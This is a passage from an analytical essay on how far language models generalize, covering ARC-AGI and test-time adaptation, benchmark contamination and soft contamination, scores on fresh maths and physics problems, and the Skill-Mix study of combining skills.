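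Another experiment makes it harder to apply this result to frontier models. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a model with about half a million weights had learned the rule by the time it became accurate. A model with 86 million weights became accurate much sooner but was using a shortcut, and it took about 6.5 times as long to develop the rule. The extra capacity made the shortcut easier to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the outcome as depending on whether a model needs fewer passes through the data to memorize or to generalize. Frontier models have vastly more capacity than either of Li and Webb's models, but their data is also vastly more varied, and it isn't clear which difference matters more.

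Experiments on small models can show that variety determines whether a model learns a shortcut or a rule, because the experimenter changes nothing else, but they can't show how often frontier models learn the rule. Li and Webb say it is unclear how the process unfolds with mixed data, long training and post-training. Their models also reproduced only the part of the mechanism found earlier in large language models that works out a rule, not the parts that apply it. The swapped test was also far from a new domain, since every token was familiar and the rule had not changed.

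### Separating variety from coverage

Both views predict that a model trained on more varied data will do well on more tasks. The variety may lead the model to learn general rules, or it may put something similar to the test into the training data. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to add variety while keeping the tested material out. Li and Webb did this with their fully fixed roles, since no model had been trained on a swapped role at any vocabulary size.

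Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained models on only part of a space of tasks. In each task, a hidden formula multiplies ten numbers by ten coefficients and adds the results, and the model has to predict the output from examples in its prompt. The coefficients define a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the researchers trained each model only on directions within a set angle of one fixed direction. Models trained with an angle below about 120 degrees were accurate only on the kinds of direction they had trained on, while those trained with a larger angle were accurate on every direction, including those opposite the centre of the training region.

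This sudden change is weaker evidence of a general method than it looks. In ten dimensions, the directions within 120 degrees make up about 94% of the total, so few directions were new to the models. A less prominent result is stronger evidence. Models trained within 45 degrees, which is less than 1% of all directions, were not accurate on nearly opposite directions, but they already did better than they could have by choosing the closest direction from training. An earlier paper, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), varied the number of tasks instead. Models trained on up to about 64 tasks could not solve new ones, but models trained on enough tasks could. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found a similar shift from memorizing to generalizing across several settings.

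A more radical approach is to train on data with no subject matter. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models to predict sequences that describe a stack, then pretrained them on text as usual. A stack works like a pile of plates. If someone adds plate A, then B, removes the top plate and adds C, A and C remain. The stack data made up about 1% of the total.

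The researchers then trained the models on questions in which one answer is needed to find the next, such as who is the mayor of the town where a certain author was born. On one set of these questions, the stack training raised scores by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, though the models were no better at predicting ordinary text. Pushing and popping letters can't have taught the models the facts needed to answer these questions, so wider coverage is a poor explanation for the gain. The stack training also did more than leave the weights at a convenient size, because in a related synthetic task much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the weights.

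However, this transfer was narrow. The models improved on chains of dependent steps but not consistently on questions that compare or combine separate facts. Models trained on a queue, where the first item in is the first out, did worse on the questions than models with no abstract training. Stack training after ordinary pretraining did not help. If general skills depend on such fine details, developers will find it hard to predict which training will carry over to which tasks.

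The improvements extend beyond the smallest models. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting with 0.1–0.3% abstract data improved the learning of language, code and informal mathematics in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found that grids of cells that change according to simple rules worked better than web text as material for this first phase. This result is odd on the coverage view, because web text has much more in common with the later training text.

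None of this shows that the breadth of a commercial model comes from transfer. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, describes how separate teams improved GPT-5.5 in particular fields before his team combined their work. His team also works on abilities that matter in every field, such as following instructions and judging how long to think. Outsiders who see only the finished model can't tell how much each kind of work contributed.

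### Gains without new data

If the general-skill view is right, training on some fields will improve performance in others without new data for each. A developer could test this by leaving one field, say contract law, out of post-training and adding others one at a time. Contract law scores should rise as the developer adds other fields, while on the coverage view they should stay nearly flat until the developer adds contract law itself. Academic researchers can run smaller versions by training on one domain and testing on another, and outsiders can check whether scores in different fields rise together.

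The gains should also depend more on shared structure than on shared subject matter. Practice at finding faults in software should help a model more with diagnosing a broken boiler than with writing an advertisement for software. If gains appeared only in fields with the same vocabulary and kinds of document, that would suggest coverage instead.

The view is harder to test if transfer begins only above some threshold of variety, as in Goddard and colleagues' experiment and Amodei's account of GPT-2. A model trained by RL on mathematics alone might then transfer very little, and a supporter of the view could always reply that the training was not yet broad enough. Amodei did not say how many kinds of task would be enough. But past the threshold, each new environment should matter less than the one before, and companies should be able to stop building new environments for each product.

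## The case that models adapt to new tasks by reasoning while they work

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the model can still spend hours on a single problem, trying out ideas and running programs. On the adaptation view, this is mainly how models handle new tasks. Pretraining alone only lets them retrieve and interpolate, so they have to work out anything new during the task, and what they already know limits how far they get.

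### Chollet's account

François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, have argued for this view most persistently. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he described an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. The model fetches and applies the program that fits the prompt. With the right training data, this can produce any level of skill, but it fails when no stored program fits and the model has to combine several into a new one. In a talk summarized in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

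Chollet's main evidence was ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark he published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to another grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. He called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks.

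Earlier that year, Chollet had told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he doubted a language model would reach 80% within a year, and that one trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be using memorization. OpenAI had trained o3 on only about 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training set, but gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the jump came from reasoning. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Chollet as writing in January 2025 that a system that passes the test has "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems without a memorized skill. Chollet thought the test gave little indication of how much fluid intelligence such a system has.

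He was still pessimistic in March 2026, when the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of invented games. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that models know more than a person does but are very poor at recombining that knowledge to make sense of something new.

### Searching for an answer

Chollet speculated that o3 works by searching. In his account, the model writes out many lines of reasoning, each of which works like a program in English, and a second model evaluates which ones are worth continuing. OpenAI had not published the method, but o3 produced about 57 million tokens per puzzle in its more expensive run, which suggests something of this kind.

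The programmer Ryan Greenblatt built a simpler search whose workings are public. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he had GPT-4o write 2,048 short programs for each puzzle and checked each one against the example grids. This method scored 43%, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 5% or 9%, depending on the set of puzzles.

Suppose each program has a probability p of being right. The chance that at least one of k programs is right is

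1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each program the model writes has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, 2,048 attempts give an 87% chance that at least one is correct. If each has a one in a hundred million chance, that falls to about 0.002%. So the model has to know enough about the domain to make good guesses. It also needs a way to recognize a correct program, because picking one at random would still give only a one in a thousand chance in the first case.

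Greenblatt could check his programs by running them on the examples, but a paragraph of English can't be run. In Chollet's account, another model has to judge it instead, and he warned that this model might judge poorly on tasks unlike its training data. If he is right, search in plain language is least reliable on unfamiliar tasks, which need it most.

### Learning from failed attempts

A search that discards its failed attempts wastes the information in them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes *refinement loops*, which propose a solution, test it and use the result to revise it. Berman's loop, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, revises instructions written in English. The model sees the grids and a text diagram marking where its output was wrong, then rewrites the instruction. It can also merge several instructions into one, but for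 many puzzles no more than two fit in the prompt.

A loop built by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The weights didn't change, so the gain can't have come from further training. But the loops that Chollet and colleagues had seen were all specific to one domain, so people had done some of the adapting in advance.

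The model's weights can also change during the test, which researchers call *test-time training*. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turned each ARC puzzle into a small training set. If a puzzle had four examples, they hid one and trained the model to produce it from the other three, then repeated this for each of the others. Rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids gave up to 250 training items. They trained a small set of extra weights on these items and used it only for that puzzle. On 80 puzzles, this raised a billion-weight model's accuracy from 5% to 29%. Without the altered grids, the model solved fewer than half as many puzzles.

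Akyürek and colleagues had first trained the model on made-up puzzles of the same general kind, and they stress that its starting ability matters a great deal. By contrast, Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu's CompressARC is a network with only 76,000 weights and no pretraining. It trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, and Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. A system can evidently learn a good deal from three or four examples, although the designers had built some useful symmetries into this network.

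Open research problems don't come with solved examples, but some have a score that a computer can calculate. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, applied RL to one such problem at a time. The model made 512 attempts, they adjusted its weights according to the scores, and they repeated this 50 times at a cost of about $500 per problem. Ordinary RL maximizes the average score, but a researcher needs only one outstanding solution. They therefore maximized

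log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and a larger β gives more weight to the best ones. Suppose one strategy always scores 1, while another scores 2 once in ten attempts and otherwise 0. The first has the better average, 1 against 0.2. With β = 5, the formula gives the first strategy 5 and the second about 7.7, so training favours the one that occasionally does something remarkable. One run produced a program for a graphics chip that took 1,161 microseconds, where the best human entry took 1,371.

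Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the model's attempts at an out-of-distribution problem supply training data for that problem. This fits the coverage view, since the model succeeded only once it had coverage. But a model that can produce its own coverage while working on one problem is much less limited than one that has to wait for its developer to collect the data.

Other researchers have found that the main model doesn't have to change. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to suggest strategies, which a larger model with fixed weights carries out. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes an external memory that the system updates after each evaluated attempt, and reports that this was more efficient than updating weights. *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity reward to make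 the model explore more widely. All these methods still need a way to score solutions.

### Tools and the coverage ceiling

A model can also write a program to do what it can't do reliably itself. If it makes mistakes when writing Whitespace directly, it may do better by writing Python code that generates the Whitespace program. After its 2024 competition, ARC Prize noted that systems that predicted the answer grid directly and systems that first wrote a program tended to solve different puzzles, so combining the two helped.

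Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, turn this into a general argument that changing the model is not enough. Let Θ be all the settings of the weights that practical training could reach. The inputs that the model could handle are

R = {x : some θ in Θ has expected error of at most ε on x},

where ε is the error that users will tolerate. Wang and colleagues call the limit of this set the *parameter coverage ceiling*. They place two kinds of input beyond it: questions that depend on facts missing from all the available data, such as yesterday's news, and calculations that need more precision than any reachable weights can provide. A search engine handles the first and a calculator the second.

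Adding such resources can only enlarge the set, and Wang and colleagues admit that this part of the argument is a tautology. More substantially, they propose that a system use the resources by diagnosing how an input is unfamiliar, choosing between retraining and other strategies, acting on something outside the model, and checking the result, starting again if the check fails. They don't claim that any deployed system does all of this. They also concede that agents fail in new ways, such as retrieving the wrong document or compounding an early mistake, though they think these failures are easier to spot than a fluent wrong answer.

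These examples are a poor guide to new domains. People have already reported yesterday's news and built the calculator, so the model only has to fetch existing knowledge. In a domain without documents or ready-made tools, an agent would have to experiment, and the existence of a ceiling is no reason to think it would experiment well.

### The two conditions

Chollet and his colleagues do not think reasoning works everywhere. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore sets two conditions: the base model must know the domain well enough, and answers must be checkable. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) required only feedback that a system could verify, but by April 2026 the foundation required an exact measure of correctness. Both conditions make sense if reasoning is a search, because knowledge improves the guesses and feedback identifies the good ones.

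The foundation infers that a model's reasoning ability is tied to its knowledge, and finds this strange because human reasoning, it says, is not. Its evidence for this link is a set of successes in mathematics, programming and grid puzzles, where both conditions hold. These successes support the claim that the conditions are enough, but not that models need them. To support that, the foundation would have to show models failing where one condition is missing. The rare programming languages that Sharma and Chopra chose are a better test, because a computer can check the programs exactly while the training data contains few examples.

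The foundation offers no evidence for the contrast with people either. Its puzzles are poor evidence for it because they require only ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. A clever person who knows no chemistry can't plan how to synthesize a drug. It is more defensible to claim that people can learn the chemistry from much less material than models need, but that is a difference in how fast they learn.

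ARC-AGI-3 also makes it doubtful that the conditions describe a lasting limit. Its games have fixed rules, use only such basic ideas and confirm when the player has completed a level, so they seem to meet both conditions. Yet every frontier model scored below 1% in March 2026. The conditions may not be sufficient, or the models may not have known enough about exploring a game. The second explanation makes "enough knowledge" mean little more than success, so that condition becomes as hard to refute as the coverage view. By November, ARC Prize listed models from three companies above 97%, so whatever held the earlier models back was not permanent. The results cast less doubt on the need for checkable answers, mostly because the games all confirm success and so couldn't test it.

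### Whether adapting is itself a learned skill

Chollet wrote that nobody could have got o3's results by giving GPT-4 more computation. If so, o3 had learned something in training that let it use the extra computation. RL on mathematics and code may have taught it to test a guess, notice a contradiction and start again, and these habits would also help with an unfamiliar grid puzzle. This is very close to the general-skill view, except for the claim that such skills help only when a model has the time, tools and memory to use them.

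Even this difference may shrink. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses to move into the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. That began as a way of prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

ARC Prize itself offered a less flattering interpretation in September 2024, when it described o1 as a move from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". A model that has learned many patterns of reasoning will look adaptable as long as one of them fits the task, and the coverage view then applies to the patterns. One result from November 2026 is some evidence for this interpretation. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. If adapting were a single general skill, the model should have done better on the games. However, the games also require exploration, and Thinking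 Machines may have trained the model on similar grid puzzles.

### Same weights, different working conditions

An experimenter can test the adaptation view by keeping a model's weights fixed and varying how long it reasons, what tools it has and what it remembers. If the view is right, these should matter most on unfamiliar tasks. In the chess study by Pleiss and colleagues, longer reasoning reduced GPT-5's losses by a far larger amount in scattered positions than in familiar ones, though not by a larger proportion. Memory made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 63% at maximum reasoning effort when it had only its own notes to rely on. ARC Prize found that it scored 96.7% when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, even with the effort setting at "none".

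Gains should also spread furthest where answers are easy to check. A model that gets better at reasoning should improve at designing circuits or playing an invented board game, even without training on either, because it can test its ideas while it works. It should improve much less at writing wedding speeches, where it can produce many drafts but has no reliable way to choose among them. If speeches improved just as quickly without any training on them, the second condition would be wrong, and the general-skill view would explain the result better.

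## Scores on altered, fresh and unpublished problems

On all three views, a model should be able to solve a new instance of a familiar problem, such as an algebra exercise with different numbers, though a model that had only stored the answers could not. Testing on new instances can't settle which view is right, but it does show how much of a score comes from stored answers. Without knowing that, nobody can conclude much from a high score on harder problems.

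### How memorized answers raise a score

*Contamination* is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share c of a test and can solve a share p of the other problems by itself. Its score is

s = c + (1 − c)p.

If c = 0.3 and p = 0.7, the model scores 79%, which is 9 points too high. The excess is c(1 − p), so contamination inflates weak models' scores most. At c = 0.3, a model that can really solve 20% of the problems scores 44%, while one that can solve 95% scores 96.5%.

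Testers who also have a set of fresh problems, just as hard as the old ones, can take the score on those as p and calculate how much the model had memorized:

c = (s − p) / (1 − p).

The formula assumes that a model always gets memorized problems right, and that these are neither easier nor harder than the rest. But a model can train on a problem and still get it wrong. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small open model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of every problem in six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, against 42.47% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. The formula would put the share of memorized problems at only 19%, although the model had trained on all of them. On AIME 2025, a contest for American high-school students, it still scored only 40%. Training on 1.2 million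 ordinary examples, with no copies of the test problems, produced a higher average of 61.18%.

A larger model would probably memorize more, but c has to stand for the problems a model can reproduce from memory, which may be far fewer than those in its training data.

### Near copies

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for matching strings of text, which misses reworded problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a *semantic duplicate* of a test problem if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the test problem, and they call training on such items *soft contamination*. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model,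 contained a function that does the same job by a different method, with hardly a line in common.

The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. One model ranked passages by their similarity to each test problem, and another judged whether the closest ones were duplicates. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found that the RL data contained exact copies of about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, although the Olmo team had tried to filter out its test problems. The team has since fixed the error, which outsiders caught only because the data is public.

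Training a model on copies or near copies of some test problems can also raise its score on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries. The model scored 66.0% before this training. After training on exact copies, it scored 87.9% on the half it had trained on and 87.3% on the other half. Near copies worked just as well. Training on the passages most similar to the puzzles, but not duplicates of them, made almost no difference, so material on a related subject wasn't enough to raise the score.

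This result shows that the usual check for contamination can miss much of what a model gains from training on the test. Anyone comparing the two halves with the formula would conclude that the model had memorized about 5% of the problems it practised, although the training had added more than 20 points. The training had raised p itself, which can't be detected with fresh problems of the same type because the model has become better at them too.

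Spiesberger and colleagues use *shallow generalization* to mean gains that reach the rest of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains stop there is mixed. After the MuSR training, accuracy on another set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, but the model was already close to guessing on that set, so it was a poor test of whether the gains carried over. Training on near copies of MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a bigger gain than on MBPP itself. Training on near copies of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped with anything.

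The researchers also tested a more realistic proportion of near copies. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with near copies of half the MuSR puzzles, four for each puzzle. Three small models then scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half than they did after training without the near copies. The researchers had estimated a rate of four near copies per problem in 10,000 examples for MBPP, but they found no natural duplicates of MuSR. MBPP consists of short Python exercises, which must be among the most duplicated problems in the world. The experiment therefore measures what would happen to scores on a reasoning benchmark if near copies of its problems became as common as those of MBPP, which could happen if a company generated practice problems for it.

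Whether these gains count as inflation depends on what the score is used for. A student who works through old exam papers and then does better on new ones has learned something useful. But the higher score would still mislead an employer who wanted to know how well the student reasons about unfamiliar problems.

### Known problems with the details changed

Another way to detect memorization is to change a known problem in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands it. The best-known studies of this kind are from before 2025 and tested models that developers have long since replaced.

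In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with one assumption changed. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 14 + 25 makes 40. GPT-4 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 and much worse in base 9, although carrying works the same way in both. It still got some base-9 sums right, which a model that only recited sums would not have done.

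Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) wrote about 1,200 new word problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The best models of the time showed little or no drop.

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8K problems into templates to vary the names and numbers. Scores differed from version to version and tended to fall when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65%. For example, when a problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted five. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain that mistake. Nearly every number in a school exercise is there for a reason, so a model trained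 on thousands of them will tend to use every number in a problem. The same sort of bias made GPT-4 decode ciphers into fluent but wrong English.

The most recent of these studies, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026), uses a one-line problem in which Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister. The study varied this problem without changing its structure or difficulty, and the accuracy of most models swung widely. A model that applied the right rule but made careless slips would be about equally accurate on every version, so the swings, more than the errors themselves, suggest that the models were not reliably applying the rule. Many models almost never answered correctly, even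 though they did well on standard benchmarks. Control questions in a similar form ruled out trouble with reading the sentence or the numbers.

Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied widely. Both came out by January 2025, so the result is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

### Fresh contest problems

Mathematics contests supply new problems every year, and their organisers try hard to keep them secret beforehand. Balunovic et al. (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on new contests as they appeared. They found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, but the best models also performed impressively on a harder contest from 2025. A model can therefore have seen some test problems in training and still be able to solve new ones.

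MathArena also tested whether models could write proofs, which are much harder to guess than a final number. The best models it tested scored slightly under 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did much better that year, each earning 35 out of 42 points, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

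The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two AI systems earned all 42 points at the Olympiad in July 2026. One belonged to Huawei and the other to Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade any human help and that the Olympiad's organisers graded its solutions. Its model was the smallest in a family of three. Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the same problems to four other models and reported that all four also got full marks.

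These problems were new, so no model could have memorized their solutions. But few kinds of problem are better documented. The Olympiad has taken place since 1959, its problems always come from the same few branches of mathematics, and worked solutions to the old ones, which human contestants also use to prepare, are easy to find. The results are therefore strong evidence that models can solve new problems of a familiar kind, but almost no evidence of how they would perform in domains without past papers.

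Frontier models sometimes score much lower on fresh problems. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5%. Because the models might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%.

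Taken at face value, the formula gives a c of 0.77 for Sol. It gives exactly 1 for Astra, as it would for any model with a perfect score on the old test and a lower score on the new one. OpenAI does not establish that the two tests are equally hard, and newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws during the evaluation, which it can't have memorized, and solved 88.0% of the tasks in another new benchmark, which involve working out what a program does without its source code. Still, a gap of 61 points is a good reason to distrust perfect scores on old public tests.

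### FrontierMath

Since contests are designed for teenagers, mathematicians have also written harder problems and kept them secret. The research group Epoch AI runs one benchmark of such problems, FrontierMath. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the most difficult part, which has 43 problems, two of them public. The hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days. A model being tested can run programs as it works and submits a short program that returns the answer. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026 after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so earlier scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

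Scores on Tier 4 have risen very fast. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on the uncorrected version and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it. In the uncorrected Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorized solutions, they should have done better on the 28, but they did worse. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% and 50%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them and 42% of the others. Neither of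 GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant, so they don't rule out a small effect from memorization.

The June update removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back remain. GPT-6 Astra missed only one Tier 4 problem in total, so it must have solved at least 12 held-back problems, unless Epoch AI has since given OpenAI access to more of them.

Published work can contain a shortcut to an unpublished problem. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The model hadn't memorized the answer, but the problem was closer to published work than its author, who didn't know about the preprint, had realized.

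FrontierMath also checks only the final answer, whereas First Proof, a set of previously unseen research problems, requires full proofs. In June 2026, three months before GPT-6 Astra came out, the best AI system solved six of the ten First Proof problems, as Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. Astra resolved only 3% of a set of 68 open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

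### Unpublished physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists across theoretical physics for problems with unpublished solutions, and collected 50. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27.

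The researchers can't completely rule out leaks, because some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions. But the marking provides some evidence against leaks. Astra at first appeared to have missed several more problems, until the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions and saw that Astra's answers were right. A model that had memorized leaked solutions would have repeated the errors.

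Most of the problems in TheoPhysEval are variations on published work. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed a parameter, which makes the test similar to GSM-Symbolic, but with professional-level physics. One problem is to find the *Page time* of a certain black hole, roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. A published paper contains a similar calculation in five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem is set in four dimensions. One of the paper's authors took about a day to adapt the calculation.

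Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's formulas without adapting them to four dimensions, much like adding in base 10 when the problem is in base 9. Astra adapted the formulas correctly. So at least the best frontier models can change a method when a problem requires it, and have not simply replaced memorized answers with memorized methods.

Chandra and colleagues also ran every model without web search. Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, and Opus 5.5 again solved 46. Each model had only one run, so small differences mean little. Many of the problems need detailed formulas that the question doesn't supply, and the researchers conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. Even so, the models had to choose the right formulas, adapt them and often write a program to solve the resulting equations.

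The only problem that Astra missed with web search gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The intended solution bends the meaning of some of the terms in the question, and no model solved it in either condition. Chandra and colleagues think it should be possible to write more problems like it, but they chose not to because they wanted the collection to represent ordinary research. They describe the other problems as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist uses known techniques to extend a known result.

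### What memorized answers can still explain

Memorized answers can explain very little of the best models' success on TheoPhysEval or the 2026 Olympiad. If GPT-6 Astra could really solve only 70% of problems like those in TheoPhysEval, it would need to have memorized the answers to 46 or 47 of the 50 problems (c of about 0.93) to score 98%. That is not believable, because the specialists had kept their answers to themselves and had got some of them wrong. Memorization is even less plausible for the Olympiad, since its problems came out only after the contestants had finished.

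They may still explain a good deal elsewhere, particularly on old public benchmarks, as the drop from ExploitBench to newer flaws suggests. They also matter more for weaker models, which gain more from each memorized answer. Soft contamination is harder to dismiss, because it improves scores on fresh problems too. A company that trains on thousands of near copies of Olympiad problems will have a model that is truly good at Olympiad problems, but its scores on them won't show how good it is at anything else.

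These results can't establish transfer to a new domain, because all three views predict success under the test conditions. Mathematics and theoretical physics have enormous public literatures, and their answers are often easy to check. Astra could also spend up to eight hours on most of the physics problems and test its ideas by running programs. To distinguish the views, a tester would have to remove the model's access to the literature, and turning off web search doesn't do that if the model has already learned the formulas.

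## Combining known skills in unseen ways

A new combination is harder than a new instance because no worked example covers the whole solution. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations *compositional generalization*, and it matters because there are far more combinations than skills. Someone with 1,000 skills can choose four of them in

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / 24 ≈ 41 billion

ways, and five in about 8 trillion. No developer could collect examples of all these sets. If a model can use any of its skills together, its training data needs to cover little more than the skills themselves. If it can only use skills together that it has seen together, it will fail as soon as a task mixes them in an unusual way.

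### The Skill-Mix argument

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a reason to expect models to combine skills in new ways. They treat each piece of text as drawing on a random set of basic skills. A model that gets better at predicting text in general must then improve at most of these sets, including the many that its training data doesn't contain. Under their assumptions, models become competent at sets of several skills at about the same scale as they do at single skills. Arora and Goyal don't specify what combining skills consists of.

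*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests how well models combine language skills. It lists 101 skills, such as metaphor and self-serving bias, and 100 fairly rare topics. A program picks k skills and a topic at random, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that show every skill. When GPT-4 was given the topic of duelling and four skills, including everyday physics, it wrote about a duellist who called victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for a four-skill prompt.

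GPT-4 did reasonably well even with five skills. Yu and colleagues estimate that at least a third of its correct five-skill answers, and most of its correct six-skill answers, combined skills and a topic in ways that did not appear in the training corpus. They found no similar evidence for any other model of the time.

Whether a combination of skills is new to a model depends on how rare the skills and topics are in its training data, not just on how many combinations are possible. A list of 101 skills has only about 79 million sets of five, and a large corpus contains far more passages than that. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion passages of 60 words each, and one word in a million is about duelling, so about 6 million passages mention it. If each skill appears independently in one passage in 100, the expected number of these passages with five given skills is 0.0006, so the combination is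 almost certainly new. If each skill appears in one passage in 20, the expected number is about 2, and the combination probably isn't new. Skills may also tend to occur together, which would make new combinations rarer. Yu and colleagues noticed that 17 of the skills in their test were rather common on the web, and leaving them out made the test much harder for most models.

The estimate is still decent evidence that GPT-4 could combine skills in ways it hadn't seen. But skills like metaphor and syllogism can appear in the same paragraph without depending much on each other, whereas in mathematics or programming the result of one step is usually the input to the next.

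### Practising the parts separately

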